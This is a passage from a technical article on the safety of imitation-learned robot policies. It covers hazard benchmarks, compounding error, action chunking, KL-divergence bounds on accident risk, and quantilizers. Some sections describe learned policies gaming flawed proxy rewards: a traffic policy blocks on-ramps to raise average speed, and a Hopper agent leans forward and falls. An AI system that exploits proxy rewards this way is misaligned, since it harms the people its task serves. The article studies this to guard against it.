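|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5 after | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0 before | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0 after | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA before | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
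| SmolVLA after | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

The second factor, the violation rate after contact, fell for all three models. For π0.5, it fell to 39% of its old value while the first factor doubled, so their product fell by about a fifth. For π0, it fell only to 84% of its old value while the first factor grew 1.7 times, so the product rose by 43%. π0's violation rate after contact would have had to fall to 17.4% to keep the product unchanged.

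A robot that improves through practice can also fail less often per attempt without failing less often per hour. RECAP roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks but more than doubled completions per hour, so the number of failures per hour may have barely changed. The hourly risk matters more to somebody who works next to the robot all day.

These percentages are not estimates of real accident rates. Peng and colleagues ran three of the trained models on a physical arm, with 30 attempts per model in each of four conditions that approximately matched simulated ones. Across the twelve combinations of model and condition, simulated success rates correlated strongly with real ones (0.91), but simulated violation rates hardly correlated with real ones (0.09). In the familiar tableware scene, for example, one model broke no rules in simulation but broke them in 4 of 30 real attempts.

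### A familiar task with a hazard added

A policy can reproduce its demonstrations faithfully and still be unsafe if something dangerous is in the way. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real arms running π0 and π0.5. The robots put a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl as instructed more than 90% of the time. The researchers then placed a knife on the target object or stood cups along the arm's path, without changing the instruction. In more than 80% of these trials, the arm grasped the knife or knocked over the cups.

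The arms kept doing the task they had learned. An anchor would not have discouraged this, because the reference policy itself reached for the knife.

Zhang and colleagues placed the hazards so that the arm would meet them, and ran only ten trials per task. The 80% figure therefore describes how the robot reacts to a badly placed knife, not how often it would meet one.

In simulation, they moved each hazard up to ten times, stopping if the robot did something unsafe. The robot behaved unsafely in 64.9% of trials with OpenVLA, the weakest of six models, and in 95.5% with π0.5. An improved version of OpenVLA succeeded more often than the original on ordinary tasks (97.1% against 76.5%), but its unsafe rate rose to 90.5%. This is probably partly because the improved version reached hazards more often, as in Peng and colleagues' results, whereas a clumsy robot may never reach the knife.

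### Why demonstrations carry little information about safety

Most VLAs learn by minimising the behaviour-cloning loss, which Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write as

L(θ) = −E[Σ log π_θ(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l)]

Here aₜ is the demonstrator's action at time t, o≤ₜ is everything observed so far, l is the written instruction and θ are the network's parameters. The loss is low when the network gives the recorded actions a high probability, but it has no term for how hard the arm pressed or what it nearly hit.

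Dangerous moments make up very little of the data. In the LIBERO attempts that broke the force rule, force exceeded the limit for a median of 0.8% of the time steps. If the moment when a demonstrator eases off before contact takes up a similar share of a recording, a network can get it wrong with little effect on its average loss. The worst events are missing altogether because nobody can safely or ethically record robots injuring people, as Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboShackles*.

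The recordings also leave out the reason for a careful movement. Suppose an operator always steers the arm around a wine glass at the back of the table. If the glass stood in the same place every time, a network trained on the images and movements could just as well link the detour to the position of a tray. It would then make the same detour even after someone moved the glass into the path of that detour.

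Adding the safety rule to the instruction helps only sometimes. Peng and colleagues trained models on instructions that stated the rule in plain language. The share of π0.5's attempts that stayed safe after contact rose from 61% to 74% on the jar tasks but fell from 70% to 62% on the stacking tasks. Even on the jar tasks, the rate of safe completion did not improve.

Finally, attempts are often labeled only by whether they succeeded, and some systems, such as Gu and colleagues', train only on the successes. This filter removes few unsafe attempts. Averaged over the policies Fan and colleagues tested, keeping only successes would lower the unsafe share of attempts from 21.9% to 19.6% on LIBERO and from 50.9% to 45.9% on RoboCasa-365.

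A reward for success has the same blind spot, and an anchor does not remove it. Applied to whole attempts instead of single actions, the formula for the ideal anchored learner becomes

P(attempt) ∝ P_ref(attempt) × exp(reward/λ)

If every success earns 1 and every failure 0, training multiplies the weights of safe and unsafe successes by the same factor, exp(1/λ), so the unsafe share of successes stays the same at every anchor strength. One of the kitchen policies succeeded in 43% of attempts, and 20% of all its attempts were unsafe successes. If training raised its success rate to 90% in this way, unsafe successes would make up 42% of attempts.

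This is an idealisation, because a policy controls its actions but not how a slippery object responds. The benchmark shows a similar pattern, though it compares different models and doesn't follow a single one through training. Among five kitchen policies tested from the same starting conditions, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of successes that were unsafe stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. Adding a reward for speed could raise that share if the fastest way to finish is also the roughest.

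### How much better data helps

More data of the same kind reduces these faults on some tasks but has little effect on others. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations per task from 8 to 40, π0.5's safe completion on the tableware tasks rose from 64% to 80%. On the drawer tasks, safe completion never exceeded 4%, and the violation rate after contact went from 35% to 32%, then to 42%, then to 30%. They suggest that such tasks need different data, including near-failures and recoveries.

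Fan and colleagues compared several ways of using safety labels. They ran π0.5 1,600 times on one set of LIBERO tasks, labelled each attempt as safe or unsafe, and used the results for further training. The table shows how the policies then did in 200 test attempts.

| Further training | Attempts with no violation | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| Imitate random successes | 84.0% | 99.0% |
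| Imitate random safe successes | 86.0% | 99.0% |
| Imitate safe successes, mostly from the two worst tasks | 88.0% | 99.5% |
| Imitate everything, with good and bad labels | 84.0% | 99.5% |
| Prefer safe to unsafe successes (mean of three runs) | 90.8% | 98.7% |

One percentage point is two attempts, so filtering for safety had no clear effect. The good and bad labels did not help either. They are a simplified form of RECAP in which the score counts safety as well as success.

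The last method learns from pairs of successful attempts from the same starting state, one safe and one unsafe. It raises the probability of the safe attempt relative to the unsafe one and compares both with a frozen copy of the original policy, which acts as an anchor. An anchored policy can therefore become safer if its training signal distinguishes safe attempts from unsafe ones. It helped that the original policy could often succeed safely already. On one of the two worst tasks, it had both safe and unsafe successes from 19 of 20 starting positions, so training only had to make the safe ones more common.

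The gain is real, but it was shown only under narrow conditions. The three runs ranged from 88.5% to 94.5%, the test used the same ten tasks as the training, and nearly all the violations in the training data consisted of pushing a neighbouring object.

Yin and colleagues generated training data for hazards that nobody can record. They took images from real robot recordings, edited in dangers such as a knife near a hand or a full sink under a tap, and used a video model to show what might happen next. They then trained a model called WoG on 6,000 of these clips, with standing still as the correct action, and on 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. WoG then produced an unsafe action in 9.67% of hazardous test scenes, down from 98.92%.

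That effect is much larger, but the test is also much simpler, because the model sees a single image and no robot moves. Any predicted movement above a tiny threshold counts as unsafe, even one that would carry the knife away from the hand. The hazardous training images were all edited and the safe ones were not, so the model may partly have learned to recognise editing. The training also lowered the model's success rate on one set of ordinary simulated tasks from 73.7% to 64.1%.

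Standing still is also the wrong response to some hazards, such as a tap already running into a full sink. Yin and colleagues plan to collect examples in which the robot makes a dangerous situation safe instead of just refusing to act.

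## How far a copied policy drifts from its demonstrator

A robot can copy a safe demonstrator almost perfectly and still end up somewhere the demonstrator would never have gone, because small errors can grow from one step to the next. The simplest model of this compounding error is

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + ε

Here e(t) is the distance between the robot's path and the demonstrator's after t steps, ε is the copying error added at each step, and a is the factor by which an existing displacement grows or shrinks. Suppose ε is a thousandth of a millimetre and the robot takes 100 steps, which is two seconds at 50 commands a second.

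| a | An existing displacement | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Shrinks by 10% per step | 0.01 mm |
| 1 | Stays the same | 0.1 mm |
| 1.1 | Grows by 10% per step | 138 mm |

The copying error is the same in every row. With a = 1.1, halving that error delays the same amount of drift by only about seven steps, so more accurate copying is a poor substitute for a smaller a.

The value of a depends on both the machine and the policy. A displaced arm may settle back by itself or slide further away. The policy's reaction to the displacement can also correct the error or enlarge it. Demonstrations show the right reaction only if the demonstrator was sometimes displaced too.

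### Guarantees for discrete actions

The early guarantees suit policies that choose from a list of separate actions, such as the buttons in a video game. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that compounding errors grow at most with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a copy picks the wrong action with probability p in the situations the demonstrator met. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and it may lead to unfamiliar situations where the copy gets every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most T²p. With p = 0.01% and 100 steps, the limit is one mistake per attempt, compared with 0.01 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

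In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". A policy first learns from an expert's demonstrations and then runs by itself. The expert labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

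DAgger limits the extra cost to about uTp, where p is the error rate in the states the policy itself visits and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the attempt, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the old one.

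Plain behaviour cloning can also beat the old bound, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assume that the same network acts at every step, that some setting of the network matches the expert exactly, and that training minimises the usual log loss. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

R ln(N)/n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of candidate policies and n the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. A candidate that often departs from the expert somewhere along an attempt will conflict with one of the recordings, and the log loss then rules it out. The remaining candidates reproduce nearly every attempt from start to finish, which leaves errors little opportunity to compound.

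These results all depend on the copy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time, which almost never happens with robots because their commands are continuous. If an operator moves the arm 2.000 mm and the copy moves it 2.001 mm, the copy has picked a different action, even though it is excellent in practice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a copy can get ever closer to a smooth function with more examples and still miss its exact value with probability 1. The error rate p is then 1, and a bound of T²p is useless. Rounding commands to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can themselves compound.

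### How a stable machine can get an unstable copy

Simchowitz and colleagues asked how badly errors can compound with continuous actions, and they made most of their assumptions favourable to the robot. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, which means that similar states get similar actions. The machine, meaning the arm and whatever it moves, is deterministic and smooth as well. It is also exponentially stable. If two runs start at different points x(1) and x′(1) and receive different commands u and u′, the distance between them obeys

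‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

with ρ below 1. For C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the effect of a single nudge falls below 1% after 44 steps. This holds both for the machine alone and with the demonstrator at the controls. The difficulty is that the learner does not know the machine's physics and cannot try anything out. It has only the recordings.

Errors can still grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of tasks on which a policy can learn to match the demonstrator's actions to within an average error ε in the states the demonstrator visits. But for any method that returns what they call simple policies, at least one task in the family produces an error in use of the order of

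min(1.05ᵀε, 1/(ML²))

or more, where L and M limit how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. The factor 1.05ᵀ is 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. A simple policy looks only at the current state, responds to it smoothly, and adds either no random noise or the same noise everywhere. The bound applies to every training method that uses only recordings, so a better loss function does not avoid it, and neither does knowing the reward.

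The proof uses two machines that produce identical demonstrations. In a simplified version with one coordinate,

x(t+1) = ±1.1·x(t) + u(t)

where x is the displacement, u is the policy's correction, and the learner does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. Near zero, a smooth policy's correction is roughly proportional to the displacement, so u = kx. The displacement is then multiplied by k + 1.1 on one machine and by k − 1.1 on the other. With k = −1.1, the policy removes the displacement at once on the first machine but more than doubles it on the second. With k = 0, it grows by 10% per step on both. No value of k makes it shrink on both.

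Any displacement in the demonstrations would reveal the sign, but the construction excludes it. Similarly, if an operator always keeps a plug exactly on the centre line, the recordings never show the robot how to correct a sideways slip.

The simplified machine is unstable by itself. Simchowitz and colleagues get the same effect from stable machines by using two coordinates, which can be thought of as sideways and forward. On one of the machines, a sideways displacement shifts the forward coordinate, which pushes the machine back towards the centre. The demonstrator's normal handling of the forward coordinate cancels this push. A policy that copies this handling therefore removes the machine's natural self-correction and has to supply its own, but it has no information about which of two incompatible corrections is right. In the most extreme version of the example, the best compromise lets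 the sideways error grow by 19% per step. A policy that did nothing would be stable on both machines, but it would not copy the demonstrator.

The team also trained policies on a simulated system of this kind. As training went on, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning fell on held-out demonstrations but rose when the policy controlled the system. The effects of random commands died away, so they did better than every learned policy.

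VLAs are not simple policies, since they execute chunks of actions and can pick at random between quite different motions. For policies with more complicated randomness, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which large errors are rare. Suppose the sign in the one-coordinate example is unknown, and the policy picks k = 1.1 or k = −1.1 by a coin toss at each step. Half the time it removes the displacement, and otherwise it multiplies it by 2.2. After ten steps, an error remains in only about one run in a thousand, but in that run it is more than 2,600 times its original size. Most runs look excellent, but a safety argument has to rule out rare large errors.

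### Unstable machines and varied demonstrations

Some machines, such as walking robots, are unstable unless a controller keeps correcting them. For these machines, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no policy that learns only from recordings can reliably avoid exponential growth in error. On some task in their family, the error in use after T steps is at least on the order of 2ᵀε, up to a fixed cap, even though the machine is stable whenever the demonstrator controls it. Ten steps are enough to multiply the error by a thousand. The theorem applies only to machines with enough state variables. The number needed rises slowly with the length of the task and is 43 for 100 steps.

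These bounds show that a copied policy can do badly on some tasks, but not whether plugging in a cable is one of them. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert controller for a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, the copy's shortfall did not grow with the number of steps.

Varied demonstrations can also prevent the error from growing exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues consider demonstrations whose states spread smoothly over a region around the usual path, with a demonstrator who reliably steers back from disturbances. With plain behaviour cloning and a smooth policy, the error in use then grows only in proportion to T, apart from a small term for states near the edge of the data, even if the machine is unstable by itself. A smooth policy that matches the demonstrator throughout that region must also have learned roughly how the demonstrator reacts to a displacement.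 Slightly messy demonstrations can therefore be better training data than flawless, repetitive ones.

### Chunks and deliberate disturbances

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyse two common robot-learning techniques in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. Each can prevent a copied policy's drift from growing exponentially, though under different conditions, and neither requires the robot to practise.

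Action chunking works when the machine is stable by itself. While the robot executes a chunk, the policy does not react to new observations, so it cannot compound its own mistakes, and earlier errors die away. Suppose a displacement shrinks by 10% per step when left alone, but doubles each time the policy reacts to it. If the policy reacts at every step, the displacement grows by 80% per step. If it reacts once every seven steps, the displacement is multiplied by 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, per chunk and slowly disappears.

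By the general theorem, if the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the copying error, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the machine and the policy. The theorem also requires the policy to be stable in the model of the physics implied by its predictions, though that model need not be accurate.

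Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a simulated tool-hanging task, performed by an expert controller whose actions depended only on the current state. Executing slightly longer chunks of predicted actions raised success sharply, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less. In this task the policy commands positions and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which makes the combined system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

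Chunks also make a robot slower to respond. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that some systems execute half a second to a full second of motion before they look again. An arm cannot react during that time to a slipping plug or a hand that moves into its path, unless a separate safeguard intervenes.

The other practice is to disturb the demonstrator on purpose. While the expert acts, the system adds random noise to the motor commands but records the commands the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert recovers from small displacements. The noise enters through the same motors as the copy's future errors, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where those errors would grow fastest.

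If half the demonstrations have noise added to the expert's commands, the error in use is at most proportional to T times the copying error. This bound requires the machine and the policies to be smooth, and the expert to be able to stabilise the machine if it is unstable by itself. Training on the noisy commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance on HalfCheetah at high noise levels. Using only noisy demonstrations can also leave a lasting error, because the noise shifts the average path away from the expert's normal path.

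On HalfCheetah, one round of demonstrations with added disturbances did about as well as DAgger, which needs the expert to label data repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because poor early policies led it into unhelpful states. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots. For instance, shaking a screwdriver while its tip is in a screw could damage both.

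### How much drift matters in practice

According to two studies from August 2026, compounding error is a less important weakness of copied policies than the near-universal use of chunking might suggest.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated tasks, an ordinary single-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, a chunked policy 89.2% and a delayed policy 94.0%. Choosing actions less often therefore can't fully explain why chunking helps. Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks and delays reduce the worst-case growth of errors by the same amount, because an older observation comes from a time when the robot had drifted less.

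They also found that human demonstrators behave in ways a policy without memory cannot copy. Operators consistently paused for several steps before pulling a drawer open, perhaps to check their grip. The picture hardly changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the current image cannot determine how long the pause has lasted.

Zeng and colleagues compared the two explanations on a simulated task in which an arm screws a leg into a table. They trained policies that saw only the two latest images. With human demonstrations, executing six actions at a time worked best. With at least 200 demonstrations from a scripted expert that had no hidden memory, executing one action at a time worked best, which suggests that drift was a minor problem. With only 100 such demonstrations, executing four at a time worked best, so drift mattered more when data were scarce. Zeng and colleagues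 suggest that the small dataset may also explain the tool-hanging result of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues.

More data may therefore make drift manageable on many tasks, but the copied policy can still behave unlike its demonstrator. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, some policies repeatedly lined up the table leg without ever inserting it. Each movement resembled those in the demonstrations, but the whole attempt did not. Giving the policy a longer history of images reduced the problem. With 1,000 demonstrations from a scripted expert that had hidden memory, the best long-history policies succeeded 93.2% of the time while executing fewer than four actions at a time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two images.

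All these experiments measured success, which a copy can achieve without following the demonstrator's path.

### What a tight anchor preserves

An anchor measures distance only from the copied policy, so it can preserve that policy's drift from the demonstrator. Suppose the copy ends up 138 mm from where the demonstrator would have been, and the anchor keeps the learner within 10 mm of the copy. The anchor then keeps the learner at least 128 mm from where the demonstrator would have been.

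The anchor also opposes the learner's attempts to correct the drift. Take the copy with a = 1.1, and suppose practice penalises the square of the next displacement with weight c. The learner adds an edit u to the copy's action, and a squared-distance anchor of strength β penalises the edit. At displacement x, the learner maximises

−c(1.1x + u)² − βu²

The best edit is u = −1.1cx/(c + β), which changes the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.1β/(c + β). With the same copying error as before, the anchor's strength determines whether the drift shrinks or grows.

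| Anchor strength β | Growth factor a | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| c | 0.55 | 0.002 mm |
| 10c | 1 | 0.1 mm |
| 40c | 1.07 | 16 mm |
| Unlimited (the copy itself) | 1.1 | 138 mm |

If the anchor is moderately loose, the learner can stop the drift with tiny changes to the copied policy's actions, because it makes them before the drift has grown. If the anchor is more than ten times as strong as the incentive to correct, the drift grows exponentially, even though every action stays very close to the one the copied policy would take.

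The example assumes that practice rewards the robot for staying on the demonstrator's path. A reward for success encourages this only indirectly, and a reward for speed can pull the robot away from it. Loosening an anchor therefore lets the robot come closer to the demonstrator but doesn't ensure that it will.

### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply only to learning from recordings, without further contact with the machine or the demonstrator. In the one-coordinate example, the robot cannot learn the unknown sign from any number of perfect demonstrations, but it can learn it from one step of practice from a displaced position. The robot starts at x(1), sends the command u(1), observes x(2), and calculates the factor as (x(2) − u(1))/x(1). It can choose the right correction from the next step onward. A robot that learns in use collects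 this kind of evidence all the time. Simchowitz and colleagues leave open how far reinforcement learning after imitation can reduce compounding error in general.

Results from other fields suggest that the benefit can be large when an expert can label the learner's own states. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) studies the control of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. It proves that if imitation error is low in the states the learner itself produces, errors grow at most polynomially over time, whereas under behaviour cloning they can grow exponentially. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which concerns learners that observe only part of the state, DAgger performed best on every task tested.

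Expert corrections repair only some kinds of unfaithful copying. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on the table-leg task, adding 40 corrections per round. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and faulty screwing. Policies trained on an expert with hidden memory still got stuck aligning endlessly, because the corrections contained the same unexplained pauses and repetitions as the original demonstrations.

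Interaction also requires the robot to make mistakes before anyone can correct them, which learning from recordings does not. DAgger can reduce these mistakes by letting the expert control the robot for part of each early attempt. In Xu and colleagues' cable-plugging system, the anchor can also reduce drift, because it pulls the policy towards operators' corrections in states that the policy's own errors may have produced.

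## When similar actions guarantee similar outcomes

If the copied policy is safe enough and the anchor keeps the learner's actions close to it, whether the outcomes also stay close depends on how the anchor measures distance and whether it adds up the distances over a whole attempt. If the surroundings stay the same, a small KL divergence limits how likely any accident can become, but for rare accidents this limit is much looser than one might expect from such a small divergence.

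### Adding up the divergence of an attempt

One attempt at a task is a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on. The learner π produces a given sequence with probability

P(attempt) = p(s₁) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) describes how the arm, the cable and everything else respond to an action. The reference policy produces the same sequence with a probability R(attempt) that has the same factors, except that π_ref replaces π. The physics therefore cancels in the ratio P/R. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the learner's attempts gives

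KL(P‖R) = E_P[Σ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π_ref(·|sₜ))]

So the divergence of a whole attempt is the expected sum of the divergences of its actions in the states the learner visits. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) calls this the trajectory KL divergence, and Cohen and colleagues use the same identity for an agent's entire lifetime. Applying it doesn't require knowing the physics, but both policies must act under the same physics.

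*Demonstration-Regularized RL* uses the quantity to prove that, when the anchor is a clone of a near-optimal expert, the number of practice attempts needed to find a near-optimal policy is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes that the robot observes the true reward, so it does not cover harm that the reward leaves out.

A separate argument covers harm. Take any event that either happens or doesn't during an attempt, such as a cracked port. Let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the learner. An observer who hears only whether the port cracked cannot, on average, get more evidence about which policy is running than one who watched the whole attempt. Therefore

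p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖R)

This holds for every event at once, including accidents that no designer thought of. If the reference policy causes a particular accident once in 10,000 attempts, the limits are as follows.

| Divergence of the whole attempt | Highest possible accident probability |
|---|---|
| 0.00004 nats | 0.0002 |
| 0.0014 nats | 0.001 |
| 0.1 nats | 0.023 |
| 1 nat | 0.155 |
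| 5.4 nats | 0.66 |

With 1 nat, the accident can become about 1,550 times as likely. Each accident would then give the observer more than 7 nats of evidence for the learner, but it would happen in only 15.5% of attempts, and each of the other attempts would be slight evidence against the learner.

A learner can reach this limit. If the accident depends on a single choice, such as whether to force a jammed connector, the learner can diverge from the reference policy by the whole nat on that choice and behave exactly like it otherwise.

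In the last row, a three-minute task at 30 actions a second has 5,400 actions, so a divergence of 0.001 nats per action adds up to 5.4 nats. For example, suppose each action moves the arm by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, and the accident happens if the total movement crosses a line that the reference policy crosses once in 10,000 attempts. A learner that shifts the average movement of every action towards the line by 4.5% of σ diverges from the reference policy by only 0.001 nats per action, but it crosses the line in a third of its attempts.

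These figures are upper bounds, and a learner may never come near them if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Training uses the allowed divergence where that raises the score, so the bound matters most when the dangerous motion is also the faster or more successful one.

The bound is also useful only to developers who know q. To show with 95% confidence that a reference policy causes an accident in fewer than one in 10,000 attempts, they would need about 30,000 independent attempts without an accident. For a three-minute task, that is 1,500 hours of robot time.

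### Stricter measures of distance

KL divergence is weak against rare events because it averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio P/R, which grows slowly. The χ² divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖R) = E_P[P/R] − 1

For a single event, this gives p ≤ q + √[χ² q(1 − q)]. An even stricter rule caps the ratio, so that no attempt is more than, say, e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under the learner as under the reference policy. This cap limits the evidence from any single attempt to 1 nat, while a KL limit of 1 nat applies only to the average.

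| Limit on the whole attempt | Highest accident probability, q = 0.0001 | Highest accident probability, q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 0.155 | 0.095 |
| χ² divergence of 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood ratio of at most e | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any single event. Cohen and colleagues warn that a limit on it works badly even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted demonstrator. This is because the learner can add the full 0.1 to the probability of the worst event, however rare that event was, as the table shows.

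Making the reference policy a hundred times safer lowers the KL limit only from 0.155 to 0.095, but with a cap on the ratio, it divides the learner's limit by a hundred.

The order of the policies also matters here. A divergence of 1 nat measured the other way round, as KL(reference‖learner), allows the learner to cause the accident with probability 0.63 even if the reference policy never does.

### Quantilizers

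Quantilizers work by capping the likelihood ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top few percent. A 0.1-quantilizer uses the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as before, and the expected harm is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. A cap of e means using the top 37%.

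*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when this protects against a flawed score. Suppose true performance is the score minus unscored damage, and the demonstrators cause average damage k. If a quantilizer uses the top fraction q of their behaviour, its average true performance is at least its average score minus k/q. For example, if the demonstrators cause an average of $2 of damage per attempt, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20 per attempt on average.

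The guarantee holds only if everything the score omits is bad, or if the good it omits is limited. If the omitted effects can be hugely good or hugely bad, demonstrators whose average outcome is fine may be taking actions whose large gains and losses cancel out. Selecting actions by score could then keep the losses and drop the gains. Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. For a robot, unscored damage to ports and people is mostly a loss with no matching gain, so the case where the guarantee holds seems more relevant.

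A quantilizer that chooses among whole attempts caps the ratio for the whole attempt. If it chooses each action chunk separately, the cap for the whole attempt is the product of the caps for each chunk. Picking from the top 10% at each of the 240 chunks in a four-minute task would allow a ratio of 10²⁴⁰. To keep the overall ratio below e, the robot could discard only the lowest-scoring 0.4% of candidate chunks at each choice, which leaves little room for improvement. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

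Training only on successful attempts, as some robot systems do, resembles quantilizing whole attempts. If the reference policy succeeds 80% of the time, no event can be more than 1.25 times as common among its successes as among all its attempts. But events may exceed this cap under a policy retrained on those successes, because the policy cannot control how objects respond and copies its data imperfectly. The caps also multiply over successive rounds of training.

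Carey tested quantilizers on a video pinball game, a simulated car and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For Hopper, the proxy reward was how far the robot leaned forward, and the true reward combined distance and time spent upright. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations by hand. A standard reinforcement learner trained on the proxy reward leaned forward and fell over.

The quantilizers, which imitated the highest-scoring demonstrations, earned more true reward than the reinforcement learners in all three tests. On Hopper, using the top 1% of demonstrations was substantially better than plain imitation, but using larger fractions was not. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for Pinball, and a trained network may not satisfy the cap because it only approximates the ideal quantilizer.

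### Why squared distance is different

The squared-distance penalty in Xu and colleagues' cable-plugging system does not by itself limit the probability of an accident. Suppose the proposed path always clears the rim of the port by 0.5 mm. A 1 mm edit towards the rim would make the plug hit it every time, raising the accident probability from 0 to 1. A harmless 1 mm edit in free air would receive the same penalty.

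A probability bound requires random variation in the commands. If both policies add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the KL divergence mentioned earlier is d²/(2σ²) for an edit of size d. A 1 mm edit gives a divergence of 0.005 nats when σ is 10 mm, 0.5 nats when σ is 1 mm, and 50 nats when σ is 0.1 mm. Without noise, any edit makes the divergence infinite.

The noise also has to be present when the robot is in use. If developers add it only for exploration, the bound no longer applies. Carey makes a related point about continuous actions, where any single exact action has probability zero under the demonstrations. A method that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of score and imitation can therefore perform arbitrarily badly.

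Squared distance does fit another kind of guarantee, about the arm's position. Suppose the arm is stable under the reference policy's control, so that the effect of a nudge shrinks by 10% per step. If no edit exceeds 0.2 mm, the arm never strays more than 2 mm from the path it would have taken without the edits. This requires a hard limit on each edit, which a penalty does not set. The guarantee also covers only the arm's position, not the damage that a 2 mm shift can do at the rim of a port.

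### Anchoring where the robot goes

Laidlaw and colleagues ask when optimising a flawed score still improves true performance. Their example is a simulated highway where a few autonomous cars drive among people. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy reward is average speed. In ordinary traffic, commutes are shorter when average speed is higher. But a policy that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so the cars already on the highway move freely while those on the ramps never arrive.

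They call a proxy "r-correlated" if it has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. Their main theorem is

[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × {[J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)]/σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref)]}

R is the true reward and R̃ the proxy. J is a policy's average reward per step, with later steps weighted less, and the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under the reference policy. The left side is therefore the true improvement, in standard deviations. The right side is the improvement the designers can observe, minus a penalty for how far the learner's occupancy measure μ_π has moved from the reference policy's, μ_ref.

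The proof compares the standardised proxy with r times the standardised true reward. Under the reference policy, their difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that when the robot starts visiting other states, the mean of this difference can move by at most its standard deviation under the reference policy, √(1 − r²), times √χ².

Suppose r = 0.8, the proxy improves by 0.5 standard deviations, and the occupancy χ² is 0.25. The penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the true reward improves by at least (0.5 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain required a χ² of 1, the penalty would be 0.6, and the true reward might fall.

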